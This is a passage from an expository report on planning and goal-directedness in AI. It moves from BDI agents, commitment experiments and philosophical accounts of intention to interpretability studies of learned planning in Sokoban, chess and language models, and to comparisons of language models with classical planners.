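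This changes Rosie's beliefs, and the opportunity analyser proposes turning the contrast up. The option fails the compatibility filter, because Rosie already intends to fix the screen by replacing the tube. Without an override, the robot would fit the new tube. But tubes are expensive, so a sensible designer might set the override to respond whenever an option would avoid using one. Rosie then deliberates between the two options and drops the intention to replace the tube in favour of turning up the contrast, while keeping its larger plan to fix the terminal.

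Rosie is *cautious* when it reconsiders a plan because of an incompatible option, and *bold* when it doesn't. Either can be the wrong policy, as variations on the case show:

| What Rosie finds | What it does | Was this worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is down | Reconsiders and changes its plan | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and changes its plan | No, the gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating |
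| The old tube is repairable but nearly worn out | Reconsiders and keeps its plan | No |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | Carries on | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie passes up a better tube without finding out that it is better, and is still right to carry on. No design can avoid all the bad cases. An agent that deliberated only when this would lead to a worthwhile change would not need to deliberate, because it could take the new option straight away. Designers can only try to make mistakes rare, and reducing one kind tends to increase the other.

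### Bold and cautious agents on a grid

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world to test a version of this strategy. (Martha Pollack, the computer scientist, is not John Pollock, the philosopher who objected to ranking plans.) An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear while it works, at a rate the researcher chooses. In this first version, filling holes was the only kind of top-level goal, and a hole was worth the same however the agent filled it. Pollack later admitted that this left very little to deliberate about, which made it hard to study whether extra deliberation was worthwhile.

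Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finished each plan before considering another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time on needless checks. But cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they could abandon a hole that had vanished or switch to one that had just appeared nearby.

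How often an agent should replan depends on how long planning takes and whether the world changes in the meantime. Suppose a hole is ten squares away, each move takes one tick, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 ticks. A cautious agent plans before every move and needs 30. But if the hole vanishes after six ticks, the bold agent wastes another six moves, while the cautious one can immediately choose a different hole. If planning takes only a tenth of a tick, the bold agent needs 10.1 ticks and the cautious one 11, so replanning before every move adds only 0.9 ticks.

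In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack reports a larger experiment in an improved Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and got more points for tiles whose shape matched the hole. She compared fourteen degrees of commitment at eleven rates of change, and ran each combination 51 times for 80,000 ticks. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was not statistically significant at the slowest rate, where scores varied too much between runs, or at the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything.

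Commitment helped most when the world changed at a moderate rate. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so filtering helps more. But missing an opportunity also does more harm, because the agent completes a smaller share of the available tasks.

Pollack describes her results as replicating those of Kinny and Georgeff, since both experiments showed that commitment can help. The results differ for fast-changing worlds, where Kinny and Georgeff found that caution was better. The override may explain part of this difference. Pollack's most committed agent seldom reconsidered a plan before finishing it, but could do so for something important enough, whereas a purely bold agent never does.

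These experiments support Bratman's claim that commitment helps an agent with limited time, but they also suggest that a faster computer would need it less. Bratman has another reason for valuing intentions. According to Ferrero (2022), in *Introduction to Part 7*, he holds that planning organises a person's activities over time, as in growing food in a garden, and people's activities with one another, as in playing in a string quartet. Even a violinist who could replan instantly would need intentions that the other players could rely on.

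### Goals that persist

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to define commitment in formal logic. Their basic notion, from around the same time as IRMA, is the *persistent goal*. An agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is false now, has the goal that *p* become true later, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true:

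P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, later *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, later *p*)]

BEL means "believes", □¬*p* means that *p* is false from now on, and BEFORE[*A*, *B*] means that *B* does not become true unless *A* has been true first. Cohen and Levesque then define intending an action as having a persistent goal of having done it, believing just beforehand that one was about to do it. They include the belief to rule out doing the action by accident.

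PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey's plans, nearly fits the definition of a persistent goal. It stops when the goal is true in its world model, and otherwise keeps trying. It still fits the definition when it keeps trying with a broken push bar, since nothing would lead it to infer that the box will never move.

Such an agent is fanatical. It could not give up a goal even if the goal required too many resources, or if whoever asked for it had changed their mind. Cohen and Levesque therefore allow a goal to be persistent *relative to* a further condition *q*, such as "the customer still wants the terminal fixed", and the agent may also drop the goal if it stops believing *q*. This makes the definition more realistic, but the difficulty is now in choosing *q*. If *q* is "nothing much better has turned up", somebody still has to define "much better", which is the problem that IRMA's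 override was supposed to solve.

### Stored recipes and new plans

IRMA is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) system. Such systems store an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately, but most don't plan in the sense that STRIPS does. Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013), in *Planning in BDI agents*, explain that BDI programming languages have generally used a library of ready-made recipes because planning from scratch takes too much computation. When an event requires a response, the agent looks for a recipe with a matching heading whose conditions hold, and runs it. If the recipe fails, the agent may try another.

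Meneguzzi and de Silva distinguish the *goals-to-do* of such systems from *goals-to-be*. A goal-to-be describes a state, such as the parcel being in the hall. A goal-to-do is a task, and the system treats the goal as achieved when it reaches the end of the recipe. If the heading "fetch parcel" only selects a recipe, a programmer could replace it with G0034 throughout without changing how the program behaves. Drew McDermott complained about such names because they suggest a goal that the code doesn't represent.

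Adding a classical planner changes this, because a planner needs a description of the state to aim for. Xu, Lumley and colleagues, in *A Practical Operational Semantics for Classical Planning in BDI Agents*, describe a system that calls a planner when its recipes run out. In their example, a rescue robot finds a collapsed bridge in its way and has no recipe that helps. It adopts this goal:

goal(unblocked(path), low(battery))

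The first part is the state to achieve, and the second is the condition for giving up. The planner takes the robot's current beliefs as the initial state, including that the path is blocked and that there are building materials nearby. It then searches for a sequence of actions, such as gathering materials and constructing a path, that would unblock the path. The planner can also find a way to make an existing recipe's conditions true.

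A system like this is goal-directed in the structural sense when it calls the planner, but perhaps not when it runs a recipe. It also has something close to a persistent goal, with an explicit condition for stopping. When the system creates such a goal to recover from a failure, the default condition for giving up is "false", which is never met. A programmer who wants the robot to give up eventually has to supply a different condition, such as a time limit.

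### Two bombers

Bratman used two cases from moral philosophy to show that an intention is more than an expected result of what one chooses. A pilot called Terror Bomber plans to terrify the enemy into surrendering by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Another, Strategic Bomber, plans to bomb a munitions factory next to a school. He knows that the explosion will kill the children, and has decided to go ahead after thinking hard about it. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend them.

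Bratman supports this judgement by looking at what each pilot does next. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list three roles of intentions: they pose problems of means, filter out conflicting intentions, and lead the agent to track whether it is succeeding. The children's deaths have all three roles in Terror Bomber's planning. He has to work out when the children will be in the school, reject any other operation that would cause the enemy to evacuate them, and find another target if he learns that they have left. Strategic Bomber doesn't need to do any of this.

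The causal links in a partial-order plan, which record what each step supplies to later ones, show the same difference. In simplified form, the two plans are:

```
Terror Bomber
  Bomb school  --children dead-->  Demand surrender  --war over-->  Goal

Strategic Bomber
  Bomb factory  --factory destroyed-->  Attack army  --war over-->  Goal
       (other effect: children dead)
```

"Children dead" is an effect of the first step in both plans, but it is part of a causal link only in Terror Bomber's. If that effect is deleted from both kinds of bombing, a planner using Terror Bomber's action models has to find a new plan, because the bombing no longer supports the demand for surrender, while a planner using Strategic Bomber's models returns the same plan. The causal links therefore distinguish means from side effects without reference to how the pilots feel.

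They also help answer the objection that Strategic Bomber intends the deaths because he considered them as part of the whole package and chose it. Bratman replies that people can take an effect into account when choosing an option without intending that effect. IRMA allows for this distinction because deliberation can weigh every expected effect of an option, while the adopted plan contains only what the agent has committed itself to bringing about.

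However, Bratman and colleagues say that an agent should filter out options that are inconsistent with its plans *and beliefs*. The designer has to make sure that a belief about a side effect doesn't block an option that would prevent that effect. Strategic Bomber, for example, believes that the children will die. If his filter treated that belief as fixed, it would reject an operation that led to their evacuation, just as Terror Bomber's would.

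The criterion's main weakness is that it depends on how someone describes the conditions. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need the children to be dead, as long as the enemy thinks they are until the war is over. If a programmer writes "children seem dead" as the condition for demanding a surrender, the link carries that condition and the actual deaths become a side effect, which nobody would accept as an excuse. We could say that an effect is intended if it is close enough to an intended one, but philosophers have not agreed on a definition of "close enough", and the plan doesn't supply one.

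An example from Frances Kamm raises another difficulty. Suppose I give a party so that my friends and I can have fun. I would not give it if I had to clear up alone, but I expect that my friends will feel indebted to me and help. Their feeling indebted supplies a condition that my plan needs, so the plan has a causal link for it. Yet it seems wrong to say that I intend to make them feel indebted, since I only rely on it.

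To deal with this, a planner could record which effect it added each action for, as well as the causal links. A partial-order planner can satisfy a condition either by adding a new action or by using one already in the plan. I added the party to my plan for fun, and then used another of its effects. So perhaps a planner intends only the effects for which it added an action. But suppose a pilot's planner adds the bombing to destroy the factory, and then finds that it also needs the deaths to force a surrender. It must now reject any option that would save the children. The pilot seems to intend the deaths, although the planner didn't add the bombing to cause them. The record of causal links settles the two original cases well, but no simple rule for interpreting it settles all the others.

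### Is planning the essence of agency?

In *Planning Agents*, John Pollock regards the ability to make and execute plans as the essence of a rational agent. He thinks even the pursuit of knowledge ultimately serves planning, since an agent trying to catch food may have to ask questions that eventually lead to theoretical physics. He also rejects the argument that only programs that learn are real agents because the others merely do what their makers tell them. He replies that an agent that learns is also running a program, and that an agent can acquire the same knowledge by reasoning.

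This does not make every planner in this report a rational agent, because Pollock sets a high standard for planning. He calls the STRIPS way of describing actions a "kludge", because the programmer has already done the reasoning about what each action will change. His example is feeding his cat. Opening a can and putting the food in a bowl usually works, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse or the noise of the dishwasher has frightened it, and nobody could list all such exceptions in advance. A person thinks about an exception when there is some reason to expect it. Pollock concludes that a sophisticated agent must plan by reasoning and be able to interrupt its planning to find something out.

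His own program, OSCAR, plans this way, although he says it is about ten times slower than comparable planners that use ordinary search. In one test, Horatio is in a library and wants to know Beethoven's birthday and the time. OSCAR makes one plan to ask the librarian and another to go to a clock and read it. It provisionally assumes the two plans are compatible, then finds that going to the clock first would take Horatio out of the library before he could ask, so it requires him to ask first.

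For Bratman, a planning agent is also subject to norms. According to Ferrero, these include consistency among one's plans, coherence between ends and means, and some stability over time. Someone who intends to catch a train but does nothing to get to the station is irrational, and other people can criticise them for it. Pollock agrees that good agents avoid such failures, but he presents this mainly as a requirement for planning to work.

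Bratman distinguishes the two projects in an article on the stability of intention. He defends one account of when it is rational for reflective people to reconsider, and conjectures that a different one may suit the design of a planner with limited resources. On the second account, a habit of reconsidering is good if it has good long-term results, and a decision is good if it comes from such a habit. The Tileworld experiments measured something similar. An override that gets a high average score is good even if it sometimes makes the agent miss a hole.

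### Norms that a program cannot break

Suppose IRMA's filter worked perfectly, so that the agent could never adopt two incompatible plans. The agent would always conform to the norm of consistency, but it is not obvious that it would be *following* the norm. Similarly, we don't usually praise a chess program for playing fair if it can generate only legal moves. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has argued that a principle can guide people only if they can violate it. Kant made the related point that "ought" would not apply to a perfectly rational will, because such a will would always do what reason requires.

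This argument doesn't exclude the programs described here, because they can break the norms. A leaky filter sometimes lets in a plan that conflicts with another. OSCAR briefly accepts a combined plan that would fail if Horatio did things in the wrong order. An IRMA agent's plan can be about to fail because the agent has no means to carry it out. Each of these is a lapse by Bratman's standards. The last two programs are designed to detect and correct such lapses, whereas a broken calculator has no way to detect its wrong answers.

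Detecting and correcting lapses is at least part of following a norm. On a stricter view, the agent must also accept the norm as its own. IRMA's designers chose consistency, and the agent cannot evaluate whether consistency is worth having. Bratman and colleagues suggest one step in this direction. An agent that noticed it was wasting time on fruitless deliberation could make its override less sensitive, and one that noticed it was missing too many opportunities could make it more sensitive. It would then be revising its standard for when to reconsider, although it would still use its designers' measure of wasted time.

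But the stricter requirement may exclude too many people. Most people who would never knowingly book two trains for the same hour have not thought about why their plans should be consistent. They notice the clash, feel that something has gone wrong and cancel one of the tickets. A program can also detect the clash and cancel a ticket. If the program still isn't following the norm, the difference must be the person's feeling that something has gone wrong, or what the person could say if asked.

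## Neural networks that learned to plan

People wrote the planning procedures that STRIPS, IRMA and the delivery planner use, but a neural network is trained instead. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the network does well, and people then have to find out how it does it. A network that solves hard puzzles may have learned to plan, or it may have learned many shortcuts, each linking a familiar-looking situation to a move that usually works.

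Block's chess table shows that we can't tell which it is from good play alone. But researchers can read and change every number inside a network while it runs. The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game.

### Pushing boxes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an 8×8 grid. The player has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning in general.

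The network follows a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues published in 2019. Its memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the numbers for one square affect those for neighbouring squares. The network updates this memory three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a *tick*.

The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. It received a reward for getting boxes onto targets and a small penalty for every step. It was given no action models, no search procedure and no games played by a planner to copy.

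Networks of this design behave as if they plan. They do better at Sokoban than MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of its environment and searches through it. They also do better with extra computation before they act. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the solve rate of a similar network improves by 4.7 per cent if it receives the opening position ten times before it has to act. A look-up table would gain nothing from the delay, but a collection of shortcuts might if some of them used the results of others.

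### Reading a route from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that a network that plans in Sokoban would store, for each square, the direction in which the player will next push a box off it and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either could also be "never", meaning that the move won't happen.

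To check, they trained *linear probes*. A probe takes the 32 numbers for one square, calculates a weighted sum for each of the five possible answers, and predicts the answer with the highest sum. A probe this simple could hardly compute Sokoban strategy, so if it predicts well, the information is probably already in the network's memory. The probes predicted the network's later moves far better than similar probes that were given the board instead of the memory.

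The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. The network also revised its routes. In one level, the arrows first showed a short, blocked route, then changed to a longer, open one. In another, a box's route switched to a different target.

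Bush and colleagues then made the network stand still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows increasingly matched its later behaviour, as one would expect if it was still improving its plan. They also tested copies of the network saved at different stages of training. The network began to solve extra levels when given more thinking time only once the arrows had become easy to read.

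None of this shows that the arrows *cause* the moves, because a probe can also pick up a by-product of the real decision. So Bush and colleagues changed the memory directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route, for changes to its third layer:

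| Route they changed | With the probe's patterns | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's | 80.6 | 4.1 |

For boxes, the same change to the first layer worked only 56.2 per cent of the time. Bush and colleagues stopped adding the direction once the player or box had left the starting square, so they didn't steer it along the rest of the route. The arrows decoded afterwards showed that the network had formed a new plan along the long route. This would be hard to explain if the arrows were only a by-product.

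### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues read the routes without probes by inspecting all 96 of the network's channels by hand. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. They found that 59 of the channels store routes. For example, a high number in a "push right" channel means the network will push a box right when it reaches that square. When they erased what these *path channels* had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

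They could then read from the network's weights how it extends a route. One set of weights takes a high number in a "push right" channel and raises the number one square further right. Another set does the same in the opposite direction. In simplified form, this is how the network fills in a route for a box on square 1 and a target on square 6:

```
Square            1   2   3   4   5   6
                 box                target
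At first          >               >
Next              >   >       >   >
Then              >   >   >   >   >
```

Other weights make a route change direction. They are weaker than the weights for going straight, so the network tends to turn a route only when it can't continue straight.

Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. The weights that extend a route also carry these negative numbers back along it, erasing the steps that led to the wall. An alternative route can then replace it. If two routes for the same box remain, their channels suppress each other until only the slightly stronger route is active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

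This procedure has something in common with both of the methods from the parcel errand:

| | Backward chaining | A* | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | The goal | The present state | Boxes and targets at once |
| Stores | Sets of conditions | Whole states | Preferred directions for each square |
| At a dead end | Drops the branch | Takes another state from its list | Erases the route step by step |
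| Favours short plans | If it tries them first | By counting actions | Because short routes connect first |

Searching from both ends can save a lot of work. If every position has three possible moves and the solution takes ten, a search from one end may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Two searches that meet in the middle examine 3⁵ = 243 each, or 486 in total. Storing directions instead of states also saves memory. Four boxes and a player can occupy an empty board in about 38 million ways, but the network has only 32 × 3 × 64 = 6,144 numbers for its channels. However, the network keeps no list of the positions it has ruled out, so it isn't guaranteed to find a solution when one exists.

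Taufeeque and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to control the network. The network normally takes the shorter of two paths because that path connects first, and they were able to use this to make it take the longer one. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a forty-by-forty level when they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks they had trained separately.

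*Interpreting Emergent Planning* also reports signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the same probes to recurrent Sokoban networks with different numbers of layers. The networks with fewer layers seemed to plan less within each move and to make up for it by continuing to plan over later moves. They solved almost as many levels as the networks with more layers.

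### New walls and new rules

The Sokoban network is goal-directed in the structural sense. Its channels represent where the targets are, and the backward routes start there. Its weights contain part of a world model, because they encode how each push changes a box's position and that boxes can't pass through walls. The target representations and this partial model together produce the route that causes the network's moves. Bush and colleagues also show levels in which the decoded plan adapts when walls appear or disappear during play.

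The network handles changes to the walls much better than changes to the rules. If the player became able to pull boxes, a STRIPS programmer would add one action description, whereas the network would probably need more training. Similarly, if putting boxes on targets began to lose points, the network would keep doing it until training changed its weights, much as the rats that Adams trained for 500 presses kept pressing for food that made them ill. Model-free training can therefore produce a planner, but one that plans for the kind of goal it trained on.

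Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from Hubinger and colleagues for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. They compare the numbers in the path channels to estimates of how good each direction is. The evidence for a search is strong, but the objective is harder to find, because each number applies to a direction on one square, not a whole plan, and leaves out the small penalty for each step that was part of the training reward. The network still favours short routes, but only because of the order in which routes connect. Shortcuts may still play a part in the 21 channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret.

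### Looking ahead in chess

Leela's chess network had more help in training than the Sokoban network, because it learned to predict the results of a tree search by an earlier version. It could have learned to look ahead from that search, or merely learned which moves the search tends to choose. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of future moves inside the network while it played without search.

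Jenner and colleagues took about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chose the knight move only because such moves often work, h4 should have no special importance. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its internal numbers for one square into its run on the original board. On average, copying the numbers for the square of White's second move lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying those for even the most influential unrelated square would have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

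Jenner and colleagues also found that a simple probe could identify White's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, against 15 per cent on an untrained network. But they had chosen positions where look-ahead was likely, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it does so depends heavily on the position.

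*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 chess puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong even though the right move ranks first in one of its middle layers. The look-ahead works normally in these positions, and in 97 per cent of them the network's estimate of the result is higher after the right move than after the move it plays. The right moves are mostly checks and captures, often with a sacrifice, and the last layers tend to replace them with quieter moves. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

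The represented future affects the network's choice but doesn't always determine it. The quiet moves seem to come from a learned preference that is sensible in most games, which is the kind of shortcut a sceptic would expect. Rats also appear to combine habits with goal-directed action, so this preference doesn't rule out real look-ahead. But finding a planning mechanism in a network doesn't guarantee that the network will act on the plan.

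### A rhyme before the line

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined, among other things, how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. According to Anthropic, the researchers expected the model to write each line word by word without much forethought, and to look for a rhyme only near the end.

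The researchers found instead that the model selects possible rhymes before it starts the line. After a line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the pattern for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar".

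A planner would also choose the words in between so that they lead to the ending. For example, a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" rather than "a" before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this *backward planning*, and calls selecting the ending in advance *forward planning*. The paper reports evidence of both in 23 openly available models.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) is more doubtful about the backward part. In one experiment, the researchers steered Qwen-3 models towards a different rhyme, and the larger models ended the line with it. The researchers then removed the steering and the last word, but kept the words that the steered models had written before it. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. This figure is probably too high for verse in general, because the test used only couplets that the models had rhymed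 successfully. But it suggests that the words leading up to the new ending had done little to prepare for it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about the rhyme is concentrated at the last word of the first line and the line break after it, and that the signal at the line break appears only in larger models. This supports the claim that models store a rhyme early, but a model may still be using a fairly simple shortcut, in which it stores a suitable word, writes a fluent line and uses the word when it fits. Such a model would be goal-directed in a thin sense, since the stored word would affect the output, but it would not work back from the ending to the steps that make it possible, which the General Problem Solver could already do.

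### A language model in a maze

A low behavioural score can reflect either a weak goal or poor ability, and critics such as Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such scores measure goals at all. Arghal, Chen and colleagues therefore combined behavioural scores with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received a text map and had to reach a goal square, choosing one step at a time.

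The model chose good steps less often on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so it was not relying on a preference such as moving up and to the right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

A planner that worked backwards from the goal would fetch a key only if a door was in the way. With no door on the grid, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its bad steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress, as in many games. If so, some of its success with the locked door may also have come from that association.

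The probes recovered an imprecise map from the model's internal numbers. On average, the decoded positions of the player and the goal were less than two squares from the real ones, but the walls were much less clear. Arghal and colleagues used these maps to examine the model's mistakes. About 58 per cent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so the model may have been making sensible moves on a faulty map.

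On average, the decoded map explained the model's steps less well than the real grid did, with 82.5 per cent of the steps right on the decoded map and about 87 per cent on the real one. The opposite result would have been excellent evidence. Arghal and colleagues think that reducing a blurred map to one definite position loses information. When they allowed several possible positions for the player and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more steps than the real grid did. But allowing more positions makes it easier for a step to count as right by chance.

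They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten steps from its internal numbers at a single moment. It predicted the next step correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent afterwards. It predicted all of the next five steps correctly 7.3 per cent of the time at best, using the numbers from before the reasoning. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, although a guesser who knew that paths often continue in a straight line would do better.

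The main gap is causal evidence. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the player or goal had been moved, the model's steps changed only if they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes could read the map had no effect. The model has information about the goal and something like a plan, but nobody has shown that changing the decoded plan makes the model follow a different one, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

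### What competence reveals about a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Pengi fits this view fairly well. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that this view can't be true of an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals.

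Their theorem is about an environment with a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and at least two actions. Action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent sees the complete state, receives a goal and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can observe what the agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate *P̂* of every such probability, with an error of at most

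|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose that a robot's key opens a stiff lock 80 per cent of the time, and that the robot does at least 80 per cent as well as the best possible agent. Then *P* is 0.8 and δ is 0.2:

| Longest sequence of subgoals (*n*) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.06 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that can't both succeed. We could ask the robot to try the lock 100 times, and let it choose in advance between "it opens at most 50 times" and "it opens more than 50 times", with a different first move for each. A competent robot will choose the second. If we raise the number from 50, it will switch to the first at around 80, so we can infer that each try has about an 80% chance of opening the lock. A robot that switched at 60 would fail too many of its chosen goals to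 count as competent.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that are good only at goals they can achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's behaviour reveals nothing useful about the probabilities, even if the agent always chooses perfectly, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

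An agent can have a world model of this kind without planning. Planning uses a goal and a world model to work out what to do, whereas the theorem lets us derive a world model from an agent's goal and actions. If a version of Block's table covered every goal as well as every situation, and its entries were good enough, it would satisfy the theorem and we could calculate the probability for the lock from it. But the table itself would never calculate that probability, and the probability would not cause any of its moves.

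*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. The structural sense of "goal-directed" also requires the model to help cause the choice. The theorem makes this more likely for real systems, since none could store a table for every goal. But researchers still have to look inside a particular system to find out whether it uses a model, as they did with the Sokoban networks.

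### Language models against classical planners

For several years, language models did badly at ordinary planning problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 106 blocks-world problems in one test, but only 3 when the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names. Such changes don't affect a classical planner. Drew McDermott, the critic of "wishful mnemonics", had disguised names in the same way in a 1998 competition for planners.

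A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of a set of small blocks-world problems. The planner Fast Downward solved all of them almost instantly.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found a very different picture with newer models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They created 360 new problems of eight types from a recent planning competition, some of which need plans of more than a thousand steps. The models could not use other software, and a separate program checked every plan. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem. In one version of the test, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string:

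| | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Results varied widely between types of problem. With normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On Sokoban problems, Gemini solved only 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The language models also used far more computing power, and they can't guarantee that a plan is correct or as short as possible.

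The results with random names show that the best model no longer depends much on familiar words, but memories of similar problems may still have helped it. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure alone, including Sokoban and the blocks world. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer problems of those types when the names were random.

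In the blocks world, the model often put every block on the table first, a simple recipe that needs hardly any search. A learned recipe would explain the score as well as general planning would. A recipe is a less likely explanation for less convenient problems, and plans of several hundred correct steps are hard to produce without tracking what each step changes. But a plan's correctness doesn't show how the model found it, and the written reasoning may leave out part of what caused the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro can probably solve many problems that the Sokoban networks could not represent, but the evidence that a stored goal and a world model cause its choices is weaker than for those networks, because nobody has yet changed a plan inside it and watched it follow the new one.
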